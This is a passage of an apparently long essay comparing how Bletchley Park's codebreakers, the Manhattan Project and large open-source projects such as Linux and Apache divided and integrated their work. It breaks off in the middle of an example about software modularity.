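Turing devised *Banburismus*, a way to rule out most of the wheel orders before using a bombe. It compared pairs of messages that might have been enciphered with the wheels passing through the same positions. Some letters are much more common than others in German, so if you lay one German text above another, the same letter appears in both at about one place in 17. Two enciphered messages keep these matches if the wheels were in the same positions for both; otherwise, letters match at only about one place in 26.

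Clerks punched the messages into long sheets printed in the town of Banbury, which gave the method its name. They slid one sheet over another and counted the holes that lined up. Turing worked out how to score the result. Each match multiplies the odds that the two messages are correctly aligned by 26/17, or about 1.5, and each mismatch multiplies them by about 0.98. If two messages overlap by 200 letters and 20 of them match, the odds of a correct alignment go up about a hundredfold. Turing used logarithms, in a unit called the *deciban*, so that people could add up evidence from many comparisons instead of multiplying the odds.

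The clerks could compare each pair of messages without knowing about the others. A codebreaker then had to fit the most promising alignments into one consistent pattern, which was an integrator's job. The pattern showed where the right-hand wheel turned its neighbour. Since wheels I to V did this at different points, the codebreaker could often tell which wheel was in that slot and, with luck, identify the middle wheel too. Banburismus reduced the 336 possible wheel orders to between three and 60, or between one and 20 bombe runs.

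The method also depended on the German navy's bigram tables, which operators used to disguise the starting positions they sent with each message. The British captured some at sea, and Hut 8 reconstructed others from messages it had broken. Without the tables, neither Turing's mathematics nor a larger staff of clerks would have been enough.

Hugh Alexander, who later ran Hut 8, wrote in his internal history that "if anyone was indispensable to Hut 8 it was Turing". Sale quotes this verdict in *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II*, along with Alexander's recollection that Turing was at first the only codebreaker who thought the problem worth tackling. Birch had been told at the start of the war that all German codes were unbreakable. Once designed, the bombe still had to be built, and A. P. Mahon, another member of Hut 8, recorded "long and bitter battles" over whether to produce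 it on a large scale. Smith explains that the bombe was expensive and nobody could be sure it would work. Mahon gave most of the credit for winning those battles to Travis, and some to Birch.

### Tutte and the Lorenz machine

The German army's high command used a different machine for its most important messages, made by the Lorenz company and called Tunny at Bletchley. Teleprinters represent each letter by five signals, each either on or off. Tunny produced a stream of extra letters, called the key, and combined it with the message signal by signal. Matching signals became "off", and differing signals became "on". Combining the result with the same key again gave back the message. The key came from twelve wheels, which *Colossus*, an illustrated history, describes as standing in a row "like plates in a dish rack".

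Bletchley's codebreakers knew none of this until a German operator made a mistake in August 1941. He sent a message of about 4,000 letters, and when the receiving operator asked him to repeat it, he retyped it using the same settings but abbreviated some words. John Tiltman, a veteran codebreaker, combined the two enciphered texts. Because both used the same key, the key cancelled out and left a mixture of two nearly identical German texts. Tiltman separated them by guessing words in one and checking whether sensible German appeared in the other. He could then work out almost 4,000 letters of the key.

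Bill Tutte, a mathematician in his twenties, took only the first of the five signals in each key letter and wrote them out in rows, looking for repetition. When he tried rows of 575, he saw repeats along the diagonals, which suggested that he should have used 574. Since 574 is 14 × 41, he tried rows of 41 and found even more repeats. He concluded that the machine had a wheel with 41 positions. Tutte and his colleagues worked out the rest of the machine by early 1942, although nobody at Bletchley saw one until the war was nearly over.

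Each step depended on the one before it. Tiltman could extract the key only after a German operator made a mistake, and Tutte could look for patterns in the key only after Tiltman had extracted it. More people might have tried different row lengths, but only after someone had thought of writing the key out in rows.

Codebreakers who knew how the machine worked still had to find the settings for each message. A section under Major Ralph Tester, called the Testery, at first did this by hand. In November 1942 Tutte discovered a statistical method that involved trying every combination of starting positions for two of the wheels, which had 41 and 31 positions, or 1,271 combinations in all. For each combination, somebody would have to go through the whole message and count how often a certain pattern occurred, because the right combination would produce the pattern slightly more often than chance.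 A 5,000-letter message would need more than six million comparisons, which would take one person over ten weeks at one per second, day and night.

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, took on the job of mechanising this in December 1942, and his section became known as the Newmanry. Its early machines were unreliable. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, led a team that built Colossus, a much faster machine and one of the first programmable electronic computers. It read 5,000 letters a second, so it could go through the same message 1,271 times in about 21 minutes.

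According to Michie and Good's *General Report on Tunny*, which members of the Newmanry wrote just after the war and Tony Sale published online in 2001, the section started in April 1943 with 18 people. After three months it was solving its part of the settings for two or three messages a week. By April 1945 it had 325 people, including 273 Wrens and only 22 codebreakers, and in one week that spring it solved its part of the settings for 358 messages. Staff had grown 18-fold and output more than a hundredfold. The difference came largely from ten Colossus machines, though the section had also learned to avoid mistakes in its data.

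Those mistakes mattered because one letter missing from the middle of a tape misaligned everything after it, and the search would then almost certainly fail. About 600 people at an intercept station in Knockholt, Kent, recorded the messages and prepared the tapes. The Newmanry made each of its own tapes twice and compared the two copies, much as de Prony's workshop had repeated its sums. According to Michie and Good, the section did not at first see how important such checks were, and most people there blamed its poor early results largely on incorrect tapes.

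In principle, the Newmanry used statistics to find the settings of five wheels, and the Testery used its knowledge of German to find the other seven. George Vergine, an American who worked in the Newmanry, wrote that the division was never so clear in practice. Either section could solve some problems that officially belonged to the other, and there was rivalry between them. Their different skills suggested where to divide the work, but the division remained useful only because people were willing to work on the other section's problems.

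### Factory methods and college habits

Bletchley's managers ran different sections in very different ways. The typists who decoded messages had dull work, and many were conscripts. In a post-war review that Grey and Sturdy quote, Nigel de Grey, the deputy head, wrote that "factory methods" had become necessary. Managers recorded output "per watch, per machine and per girl", and moved staff to cope with busy hours. By contrast, according to an internal history, Hut 3 had "an exceptional freedom", in which people who did their work well could do it in their own way.

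The Newmanry used both fixed and rotating jobs. Wrens worked fixed shifts at fixed jobs so that they could become skilled at them. Codebreakers changed jobs and colleagues every week, and took turns at research. This caused some administrative trouble, and the section later extended turns in the two most responsible jobs to three weeks. But Michie and Good report that most of the important ideas came to codebreakers during routine work. The codebreakers recorded these ideas in a shared log and developed them during their research weeks. They all discussed new methods at a weekly "Tea Party".

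The Wrens did not have the same opportunities, although several showed ability in codebreaking. None had studied mathematics at university, and they could not follow the mathematical style of the research logs. The section did not set up a committee to organise teaching until January 1945. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference in ideas came from ability and how much from the jobs people had.

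Codebreakers in Hut 6 also did a lot of routine work themselves. One person in each Watch spent the whole shift writing down the beginnings of messages, to look for new cribs and keep track of old ones. Codebreakers drew up their own menus until a few months before the end of the war in Europe. Arthur Lewis thought an American Hut 6 would have given more of this work to machines and clerks. He attributed the British practice partly to a shortage of suitable machines and staff, and partly to a belief that codebreakers should stay in constant touch with routine work.

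Hut 6 also recruited clever people for dull jobs such as registering messages. Arthur Lewis thought this wasted some talent and made people more dissatisfied than necessary, but it gave the section able people to call on in an emergency.

Working directly with the material could help codebreakers notice useful connections. *The History of Hut 6* describes a German code for numbers, which somebody had made by writing the digits above the first five plugboard pairs used that day by another network, called Orange. Breaking the number code therefore revealed part of Orange's plugboard settings. The codebreakers noticed this as soon as they broke the first such code, and from then on they made sure to intercept those messages and break them early. A clerk told to decode numbers would have had no reason to compare them with a plugboard. This is only one example, however, and neither Hut 6 nor the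 Newmanry tried keeping codebreakers away from routine work.

### A factory or "a chaos that worked"

Historians disagree about what kind of organisation Bletchley was. Jon Agar argues in his 2003 book *The Government Machine* that it changed from a sort of college into an industrial bureaucracy. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* (Smith, 2014) quotes Agar's description of that bureaucracy, which includes a detailed division of labour, "an emphasis on through-put, and innovative mechanization at bottlenecks". The bombes and the decoding typists fit this description well.

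Grey and Sturdy emphasise how confused Bletchley's organisation was. Its staff belonged to the army, navy, air force, Foreign Office, Post Office and other bodies, each with its own rules, and a major might work for a lieutenant or a younger civilian. In *Decoding Organization*, Grey quotes a 1943 memorandum in which de Grey wrote that any ordinary tribunal would send a person who proposed such a scheme to an asylum for a rest cure, but added that Bletchley had been successful. In *A Chaos that Worked* (2010), Grey and Sturdy argue that the chaos was a key to this success. Reisz (2010), in *What's intelligence got to do with modern management?*, reports their suggestion that modern managers might learn from it.

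An episode in 1941 supports parts of both accounts. That October, Turing, Welchman, Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry of Hut 6 bypassed their superiors and wrote to Winston Churchill, the prime minister, to complain that they did not have enough staff, including clerks and typists. Churchill ordered his officials to give them what they needed as a matter of extreme priority. Bypassing superiors is not how a factory normally works, but the four codebreakers were asking for what a factory needs, which was enough people to do the routine work that followed from their ideas.

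The agency's head, Alastair Denniston, lost control of Bletchley in early 1942, and Travis took over. Smith reports that one historian of British intelligence directly links this to the letter, and that arguments over who could use the few bombes also contributed. Travis created a more elaborate management structure, and the staff grew from 1,576 in March 1942 to 8,743 at the end of 1944. But in Smith's account, the leaders mechanised the work bit by bit, usually when a crisis forced them to, and did not set out to build a factory.

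Grey argues that Bletchley was both, with factory-like and college-like sections "twisted together". This fits the evidence better than either label alone. It is harder to show that the confused command structure helped. Grey and Sturdy believe that people cooperated well because the structure was so loose, but de Grey, in his post-war review, blamed it for almost constant quarrels with the armed services. No one can compare Bletchley with a version of itself that had a tidier structure. The Newmanry suggests, however, that codebreakers could have their freedom without the chaos. It kept detailed statistics, had committees to plan its staff and machines, and made its operators record their work, while its codebreakers still swapped jobs and argued over methods at tea.

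## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, compared with nearly 9,000 at Bletchley Park's peak. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, takes this figure from a once-secret report on the project's personnel. Smith gives the usual round numbers of 130,000 people and $2 billion. Turnover was so high that, by Wellerstein's estimate, about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war.

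Few of the Manhattan Project's workers did research. Most built or operated the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which made the material for the bombs. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) puts the workforce of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, at just over 2,200 in May 1945. About half were soldiers with technical training. The laboratory therefore had less than 2% of the project's peak workforce, though universities such as Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley employed other researchers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the theoretical physicist who directed Los Alamos, had first guessed that six scientists might be enough, or several hundred people including support staff.

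Most of the plant work was modular enough for people to come and go. On Hanford's construction site, turnover averaged 20% a month. Among the people who operated the Oak Ridge plants it was 6.6%, which still adds up to more than half the workforce in a year. Most workers did not know what the project was for. One Oak Ridge recruit, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, asked at his interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret. Leslie Groves, the army engineer who commanded the project, wanted this secrecy. His difficulty was that the plants had to make materials nobody had made in quantity, for a weapon that had not yet been designed.

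### Building every route at once

Physicists knew of two materials that might work in a bomb. One was a rare form of uranium that makes up 0.7% of the natural metal and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. The other was plutonium, a newly discovered element that had to be made in nuclear reactors. Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011) reports that scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium by 1941. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, wrote to his colleague Vannevar Bush that five methods looked equally promising. He reasoned that unforeseen delays could make one method six months or a year slower than another, so anyone who dropped a few at that stage might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

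Groves took the same view. He said that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money. At Oak Ridge he built one plant that separated uranium with magnets and another that pumped it as a gas through very fine filters. At Hanford he built reactors to make plutonium, in case both uranium plants failed.

Groves needed only one route to succeed, whereas a publisher with thirty translators needs every chapter. He expected to waste much of what he spent on the other routes. Suppose each route has an even chance of working and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one works is 50% with one route, 75% with two, 87.5% with three and about 94% with four. Each new route might cost as much as the last but adds only half as much to the chance of success. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised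 the US Air Force, studied such strategies in the 1950s and concluded, as Lenfle reports, that the benefit falls quickly after three or four attempts. Extra routes add less than this calculation suggests if they share a mistaken assumption, because they can all fail together.

Groves also let research, design and construction overlap. In October 1942 he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25% or 50%, but they said within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. An engineer would normally wait for a better estimate and build a small trial plant before designing the real one. But by 1943, according to Time's *Atomic Age*, huge plants for both uranium methods were going up at Oak Ridge while the experiments were still under way.

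The Manhattan Project saved time by guessing the results of earlier steps so that later ones could start sooner. It could afford to do this only because the government would pay for wrong guesses. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) contrasts the project with Polaris, the later American submarine missile, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process. It argues that the two projects needed different management because their engineers started with different kinds of knowledge.

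The uranium plants ended up each doing part of the enrichment. By the spring of 1944, neither of the two plants had enriched uranium enough for a bomb. Meanwhile, the physicist Philip Abelson was working for the US Navy on thermal diffusion, a method that the project's leaders had rejected early on. In June, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion could enrich the uranium slightly and the other plants could then enrich it further. Groves hired a firm to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant in 90 days.

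A committee at Oak Ridge then worked out the best order for all three methods. By April 1945 uranium was going through thermal diffusion, then the filters, then the magnets. In Thompson's terms, the work had changed from at most pooled to sequential.

Lenfle explains that this was possible because the interfaces were simple. Each plant took in uranium and put out slightly more enriched uranium, so engineers could connect the plants without redesigning them, and the people running one process did not have to understand another. But someone had to know how all three methods were performing to notice that, although each was disappointing alone, they might work well together. A specialist whose job was to make one method win had little reason to find out how the others were doing.

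### The crisis of 1944

Los Alamos was also pursuing several bomb designs. It put most of its effort into a "gun", which would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The designers expected the gun to work with either material, and concentrated on plutonium because they knew less about it. A plutonium gun would need only minor changes to work with uranium. A small group studied implosion as a backup.

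Until 1944 the laboratory had only minute samples of plutonium, made in a particle accelerator at Berkeley. In April it received the first plutonium from a reactor. Emilio Segrè's group measured how often the atoms split spontaneously, and found a rate five times as high as in the earlier samples. The group kept measuring until July, but the rate stayed the same. At that rate a gun would bring the plutonium together too slowly, and the bomb would fizzle.

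The project now had plutonium but no bomb design that would work with it. The gun design needed uranium, which Oak Ridge could not yet supply. By the end of July, the project had also spent about $880 million, according to the sum of the monthly accounts that a reader copied from its official history and posted below Wellerstein's article.

Segrè's measurement was a serial step, because no number of physicists could measure reactor-made plutonium before a reactor had made some. The leaders could still prepare for a bad result, and the small implosion group turned out to serve that purpose. Its leader, Seth Neddermeyer, had been working on implosion since 1943, and von Neumann had contributed important suggestions that autumn.

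Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks. Its divisions had mostly followed academic subjects, such as theoretical physics and chemistry, but he now created two for implosion. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* names their leaders as Robert Bacher, a physicist in charge of experiments and bomb design, and George Kistiakowsky, a chemist in charge of explosives. A year later the two divisions had almost 35% of the laboratory's staff. The uranium gun was by then mostly an engineering problem, so many people who had worked on guns were free to move.

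On 18 July, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that the measurement results were new and that their interpretation might be wrong. He said the laboratory should stop work on the plutonium gun immediately, but keep all essential staff and equipment so that it could resume at any time in the next month without losing more than a month.

The measurement that caused the crisis changed the daily work of hundreds of people at Los Alamos. It changed almost nothing at Hanford, where a far larger workforce was building and running the plutonium plant, because the plant still had to make plutonium. The value of that plutonium, though, now depended on whether Los Alamos could make implosion work. Hanford's workers could do their jobs without knowing this, but whoever decided whether to keep funding the plant had to know it.

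Work on implosion was also harder to divide than work on the gun. People had to work on the explosives, the electronics and the plutonium core at the same time, and a change in one could upset the others. Oppenheimer set up several committees to coordinate the work. The laboratory fixed the design only at the end of February 1945, and even then so much was uncertain that Groves reluctantly agreed to use up precious plutonium on a test. The test succeeded on 16 July 1945, a year after the laboratory had given up on the plutonium gun.

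### Compartments and the colloquium

Groves controlled information through *compartmentalisation*, under which people learned only what they needed for their own work. Scientists at Columbia or Chicago were not supposed to know what the other laboratories were doing. Groves called this "the very heart of security", but he also thought it made people work better. He wrote that it kept them to "their knitting" and made clear that the project existed to make a product, not to satisfy their curiosity.

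Events at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 suggest that he had a point. Oppenheimer had gathered leading theorists there to discuss how to build a fission bomb. According to *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, a thesis chapter on the early weapons programme, they decided within two days that they had nearly solved the problem. Edward Teller then described his idea for a much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and everyone turned to that instead. By the end of the meeting they had realised that the fission bomb would take a major effort after all.

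Many scientists thought secrecy did more harm than good. In late 1942 Leo Szilard, a physicist at Chicago, complained that he and his old friend Teller had orders to withhold information from each other. He said this poisoned even conversations about subjects they were free to discuss. Groves had wanted Edward Condon as Oppenheimer's deputy for his experience running industrial research, but Condon resigned in April 1943 after a few weeks. In Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, a short history of the laboratory's first months, Condon tells Oppenheimer that the policy meant trying to do the job "with three hands tied behind your back".

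One of Feynman's experiences supports the critics. Before Los Alamos opened, his group at Princeton sent him to Chicago to visit each team and learn about its problem in enough detail to start work on it himself. On one visit he suggested a different approach, and the team solved in half an hour a problem it had worked on for three months. Feynman was exceptionally quick, and the story is his own, but he could help only because somebody had let him hear about another team's problem.

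In May 1943 Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, proposed a weekly colloquium where Los Alamos staff would hear about every part of the laboratory's work. Groves objected that this was a serious security risk. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would also understand why they had to keep it secret, and that the meetings would make them more effective and improve morale. Los Alamos was on an isolated mesa behind a fence, which made it easier to let people talk inside. Information could come in from the other sites but needed Groves's approval to go out.

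Groves agreed, with conditions. Speakers could not discuss production schedules and were restricted in what they could say about other laboratories. Only people with science degrees could attend, which excluded most of the soldiers, including many who did technical work. Los Alamos was therefore open by the standards of the Manhattan Project but much less open than a university. It was still largely separated from the rest of the project, and its scientists could share information that other staff could not.

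The colloquium was the widest of three regular meetings at which people exchanged information:

| Meeting | Who attended | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Governing Board | Division leaders and senior administrators | Deciding technical policy |
| Coordinating Council | Division and group leaders | Discussing the work in more detail |
| Colloquium | Staff with science degrees | Hearing about the whole laboratory |

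It is unclear how much the colloquium helped with technical problems. David Hawkins, a philosopher who worked as an administrator at Los Alamos, wrote that it did less to provide information than to maintain a sense of common effort. Groves came to agree. Victor Weisskopf, one of Bethe's group leaders, said much the same about the Coordinating Council. He thought it made people feel they knew what was going on, and that this mattered even if the feeling was an illusion. Decisions about the bomb mostly came from smaller meetings, where people knew the details.

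People at Los Alamos were allowed to discuss their work with one another, but specialisation could still keep them from knowing what their colleagues were doing. In November 1943 Oppenheimer warned the Governing Board that the laboratory had become so complicated that relations between its divisions were a problem. By January a committee created to communicate with other sites was spending time on communication within Los Alamos.

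The openness was also a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Bethe's division, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Groves's rules did not stop him, but he could presumably learn more at Los Alamos than in a compartmentalized laboratory.

### The bottles at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalisation nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge, if Feynman's account is right. Collecting enough enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction. The plant's staff didn't know when the uranium they stored and moved became dangerous. The physicists at Los Alamos did, but they didn't know how the plant stored it, so neither group could tell whether the plant was safe.

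Segrè discovered the problem when he visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around large glass bottles of green uranium solution. As Feynman tells it, the army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much, but it did not know that far less can react in water.

Oppenheimer sent Feynman to inspect the plant, and Feynman found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. *Richard Phillips Feynman*, a Going Postal profile that quotes Feynman's account, says the army told him not to inform the staff about the dangers. He replied, as he had been advised to, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew about the dangers, and the army let him explain them.

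Groves had designed the interface between the two sites around what Oak Ridge delivered. It served that purpose very well, and its simplicity later allowed engineers to connect the enrichment plants in a chain. But it left out a way the work at Oak Ridge could go wrong that only people at the other site understood. The Oak Ridge staff didn't know the problem existed, so they couldn't have asked about it. It was found only because a visitor who knew the physics happened to walk past the bottles.

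Feynman told this story decades later and liked to make his stories entertaining. There was no explosion, so nobody can say how likely one was. The staff could have learned a few safety rules without being told how to build a bomb, so the episode counts against how Groves restricted information in this case more than against restricting it at all.

### Oppenheimer as integrator

Several of Oppenheimer's colleagues thought he held the laboratory together. Bethe recalled that he "knew and understood everything that went on in the laboratory", from chemistry to the machine shop, and that nobody else came close. Weisskopf said that Oppenheimer contributed few ideas of his own, but was in the room whenever somebody measured a new effect or had a new idea. Hawkins remembered that at the Governing Board, Oppenheimer would listen to an argument and then summarise it in a way that ended the disagreement.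 Once he joined metallurgists arguing over what kind of container to use for melting plutonium. He summed up the discussion so clearly that the right answer became obvious, although he did not supply it himself.

Oppenheimer was an integrator at Los Alamos, and colleagues remembered his ability to see how the parts of the work fitted together. He did not have the founding idea for implosion, and others also shaped the laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Basic research*, a review committee in 1943 recommended that Los Alamos take on plutonium purification and set up an engineering division. Holton, a physicist and historian, wrote in 1981 that people generally agreed nobody else could have directed the laboratory so well.

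Others were less impressed with Oppenheimer. Neddermeyer called him "an intellectual snob". Segrè found his learning ostentatious and credited Groves with handling the dispute over compartmentalisation sensibly. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who advised the laboratory, often praised Oppenheimer but also described him as indecisive and likely to give in to a group, and thought Groves supplied the firmness.

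Thorpe and Shapin argue that the organisation helped to create Oppenheimer's authority. In a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, *Closer look at father of atomic bomb*, Shapin called Oppenheimer a very unlikely choice for director and repeated a colleague's remark that he could not have run a hamburger stand. Oppenheimer was at first happy to put the laboratory under military control and become a lieutenant colonel. Rabi and Bacher told him that they would not join on those terms, because junior scientists had to be able to criticise senior ones. Oppenheimer changed his mind and persuaded Groves and Conant to accept a civilian laboratory.

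On this account, the scientists needed somebody to defend their way of working against the army, and only Oppenheimer could do it. They helped him take on that role and then admired him for it. They gave him credit for the colloquium, although Bethe had proposed it. When the laboratory became stricter in 1945, they tended to associate the deadlines with other people. By then a "Cowpuncher Committee" under the physicist Samuel Allison was "riding herd" on the implosion work, and Oppenheimer could stay out of the unpleasantness. *Oppenheimer*, a review in the history magazine Origins of a later book by Thorpe, also says that Los Alamos helped make Oppenheimer a leader.

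*Critical Assembly*, a technical history of Los Alamos by Lillian Hoddeson and three co-authors (1993), describes a laboratory that tried several overlapping approaches to each problem and whose structure was "by nature ephemeral", changing whenever priorities did. It also describes integration on a much smaller scale than the director's. The theorists often had incomplete data and equations they could not solve, so they had to judge which quantities mattered and find a good enough approximation. The history's best example is a formula that Bethe and Feynman found by guessing its general form and fitting it to a simpler case they already understood. The Department of Energy's *Richard Feynman*, which draws on *Critical Assembly*, says that only the most talented scientists could combine information like this. If so, integration depended on more than one person with rare ability.

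Groves was the integrator outside the laboratory. He chose the contractors, decided which plants to build and knew how each was doing. Lenfle counts him and Oppenheimer among the few people who could see the whole project. The historian Thomas Hughes thinks even this gives individuals too much credit. He points out that the Army Corps of Engineers and companies such as DuPont already knew how to run enormous technical projects, and that committees made many of the decisions. The thesis chapter on the early weapons programme argues in response that a system can have several builders, and names Groves, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who developed the magnetic method of separating uranium. Hughes is persuasive about the plants, where the companies had relevant experience, but less so about Los Alamos, because no company had ever run anything like it.

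### Separating the man from the organisation

The testimony about Oppenheimer can't show how much depended on him, because nearly all of it dates from after the bomb worked. The laboratory banned personal diaries and censored letters. Some of the warmest praise comes from around 1954, when the government revoked his security clearance and his friends were defending him. Thorpe and Shapin acknowledge this problem but still think the stories reflect what people felt during the war. The stories about how unsuitable he had seemed are weak evidence for the same reason, since people looking back could improve the story by making him an unlikely hero.

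Comparing the periods before and after Los Alamos opened is more informative. In 1942 Oppenheimer took over the research on bomb physics from Gregory Breit, who had resigned after problems with his temperament and administration. The research was spread over eight institutions, and John Manley, an experimental physicist, spent the summer travelling between them and reporting back. Oppenheimer already had the knowledge and quickness that people later praised, but he, Manley and others soon decided that working across scattered sites was a poor way to run the project, and asked for a single laboratory. Early in 1943 he had the beginnings of that laboratory but hardly any organisation. Manley and another physicist, Robert Wilson, found the site in chaos and pressed him to decide who was in charge of what. He swore at them, and they concluded that they should stop waiting for him to lead.

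Oppenheimer's ability was therefore not enough without people in one place and a structure for them to work in. This supports Thorpe and Shapin's account, though he may also have improved with practice. The comparison does not show whether the same structure would have worked under someone else.

To judge how much Oppenheimer himself mattered, historians would need to find decisions where his presence made a difference. The laboratory kept minutes of its main meetings. If they showed that disputes dragged on when he was away and ended when he returned, or that he regularly spotted conflicts between divisions before their leaders did, they would support Bethe's view. If committees settled things just as well without him, the organisation would deserve more of the credit. Historians could also study Rabi's laboratory at MIT, which developed radar and was also run by civilians, to see how well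 its divisions kept in touch under a director without Oppenheimer's reputation.

Oppenheimer's record in other jobs suggests that both explanations may be partly right. Schweber (2003), in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, argues that Oppenheimer struggled to give a community a compelling goal if it did not already have one when he took over. Los Alamos had one from the first day. The job there may have suited his gift for seeing how other people's work fitted together, and spared him a task he was bad at.

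The best wartime evidence of that gift is probably his letter of 18 July 1944. To write it, he had to know how far to trust Segrè's measurement, which staff and equipment were essential to the gun, and how long it would take to bring them back. Specialists could have told him each of these things, but he needed to consider them all together to decide to abandon the gun while keeping the option of resuming it.

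## Large open-source software projects

In an open-source project, anyone may read, change and pass on the code. Contributors mostly choose their own tasks, or their employers choose for them, and they communicate largely by email. Nobody can give them orders as Groves did, who could move thousands of workers between sites, or Oppenheimer, who reorganised his laboratory in two weeks. The best-known open-source project is the Linux kernel, the program that divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among the other programs running on it. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 as a student in Helsinki, and he still has the final say on what goes into it.

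Large open-source software projects keep public records of almost every change and much of the discussion. Anyone can use these records to count each person's contributions, whereas historians of Los Alamos have to weigh people's memories to work out who did what.

### How a change reaches the Linux kernel

A *repository* holds a project's files and a history of every change to them. A *commit* is a change recorded in a repository. A *patch* is a proposed change, written as a list of lines to remove and add. A *maintainer* looks after one part of the code and decides which patches to accept. To *merge* is to combine the changes in one repository with those in another.

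Suppose a programmer wants her laptop's Wi-Fi chip to use less power. She downloads the kernel's repository, rewrites 60 lines of the chip's driver and tests the result on her own machine. She runs a script that comes with the kernel to find the maintainers and mailing lists for those files, and emails them the patch. A reviewer replies that the chip could now miss a message while waking up. She fixes this and sends a second version, and the reviewer adds a tag, a line of text confirming that he has reviewed it. The maintainer for wireless networking then puts the patch in his own repository and adds a tag called a sign-off.

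He later asks the overall networking maintainers to merge everything he has collected, and they combine it with changes to other kinds of network hardware. Meanwhile, a trial version called linux-next combines the main maintainers' repositories so that people can see where two groups' changes clash. When Torvalds opens a two-week *merge window*, the networking maintainers send him a *pull request*, which asks him to merge their whole collection. After the window closes, he accepts little except fixes, and he publishes a test version each week. The finished kernel comes out nine or ten weeks after the previous one.

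Torvalds may never read the 60 lines. When he released version 7.0 in April 2026, he wrote that he already had four dozen pull requests for the next merge window. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, reports that 2,362 developers contributed to the release and that well over 12,000 commits were by then waiting in linux-next (*Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, 2026). Torvalds can handle this much work only because he deals mainly with a few dozen maintainers, much as Brooks thought a large project could get by with coordinating the heads of its teams.

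This arrangement concentrates the work of integrating code among fewer people than the work of writing it. According to the figures in *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026), the 20 people who wrote the most commits for version 6.19 wrote about 18% of the total, while the 20 maintainers who signed off the most patches by others supplied about 47% of those sign-offs. Jakub Kicinski, who helps run networking, signed off 991 patches in a 70-day cycle, or about 14 a day.

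### Who writes the code and who reports the bugs

Apache is a program that delivers web pages, and around 2000 it ran more than half of the sites in a survey of about seven million. A small group of volunteers started it in 1995 by collecting fixes for an existing program. Within months they replaced the old code with a new architecture designed by one person, Robert Thau. Apache's design separates the functions every site needs from optional features, which people can write as modules.

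*A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb, 2000) used email archives and change records to trace who did what on Apache over about three years. Fielding was himself one of Apache's core developers. Of the 388 people who contributed code, the 15 most active made more than 83% of the changes and wrote 88% of the added lines. Bug fixing was spread more widely, with the same 15 making only 66% of the changes that answered a problem report. About 3,060 people filed the 3,975 problem reports. The 15 who reported most often filed just 5% of them, and only three of those 15 were also core developers.

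The figures fit an argument that the programmer Eric Raymond had made in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people use and read a program, somebody will find each problem and somebody will see how to fix it. He thought this work avoided most of the communication overhead that Brooks described, because people looking for bugs have to talk to a developer who coordinates the fixes, but not to one another. A thousand testers need about a thousand lines of communication, compared with 499,500 if every pair had to talk.

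Mockus and colleagues give a similar explanation. Reporting a bug cannot interfere with anyone else's work, and many repairs carry only a small risk of doing so. People adding new functions need to know in some detail what the others are doing, or they will make incompatible changes. Apache's core developers shared files rather than avoiding this problem by each keeping to their own. In 40 of the 42 most frequently changed program files, at least two people had each made more than a tenth of the changes.

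Although people can look for bugs in parallel, someone still has to read their reports. Only 591 of Apache's 3,975 reports, about 15%, led to a change in the code or documentation. One or two volunteers went through new reports, removed the mistaken ones, answered the easy ones and passed urgent ones to the other developers. After release, users found 2.64 defects for every thousand lines of code added, compared with between 0.1 and 0.7 in four commercial projects. Before formal testing, three of those commercial projects had about six or seven, more than Apache had after release. Apache had no formal testing stage, so its users partly did the job of a test team.

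Mockus and colleagues suggested that an open-source project's core would have no more than 10 to 15 people, because members of a larger group could not keep track of one another's work. They expected bigger projects to split into several groups, each responsible for its own code. In *Two case studies of open source software development* (2002), Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb then tested these ideas on Mozilla, the much larger web browser project that grew out of Netscape's code. Mozilla also had a core and a wider community, but it used many more of the formal coordination methods found in companies. They therefore narrowed the limit of 10 to 15 to groups that coordinate informally.

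The gap between the number of people writing code and the number reporting problems widened further as Mozilla aged. According to Mozilla's undated *At a Glance* page, more than 1,000 volunteers contribute code to its Firefox browser and 400,000 people contribute through its bug tracker, a public list of problems and tasks. Mathematicians have since borrowed this kind of list. Linux also fits the prediction that large projects split up. Its top 20 authors write less than a fifth of the new commits, so no single core group writes most of the kernel, but each subsystem has maintainers and regular contributors who know its code well.

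### Measuring how far a change can spread

Apache and Linux both have modular designs. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin measured how modular a program is by applying the design structure matrix, the grid that managers use to group subtasks, to its source files. They marked a cell if the file in that row used a function in the file in that column. They then added indirect dependencies, since if file A uses B and B uses C, a change to C might require a change to A.

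For example, an email program might have four files. Screen uses Messages, Messages uses Contacts, and Contacts uses Storage:

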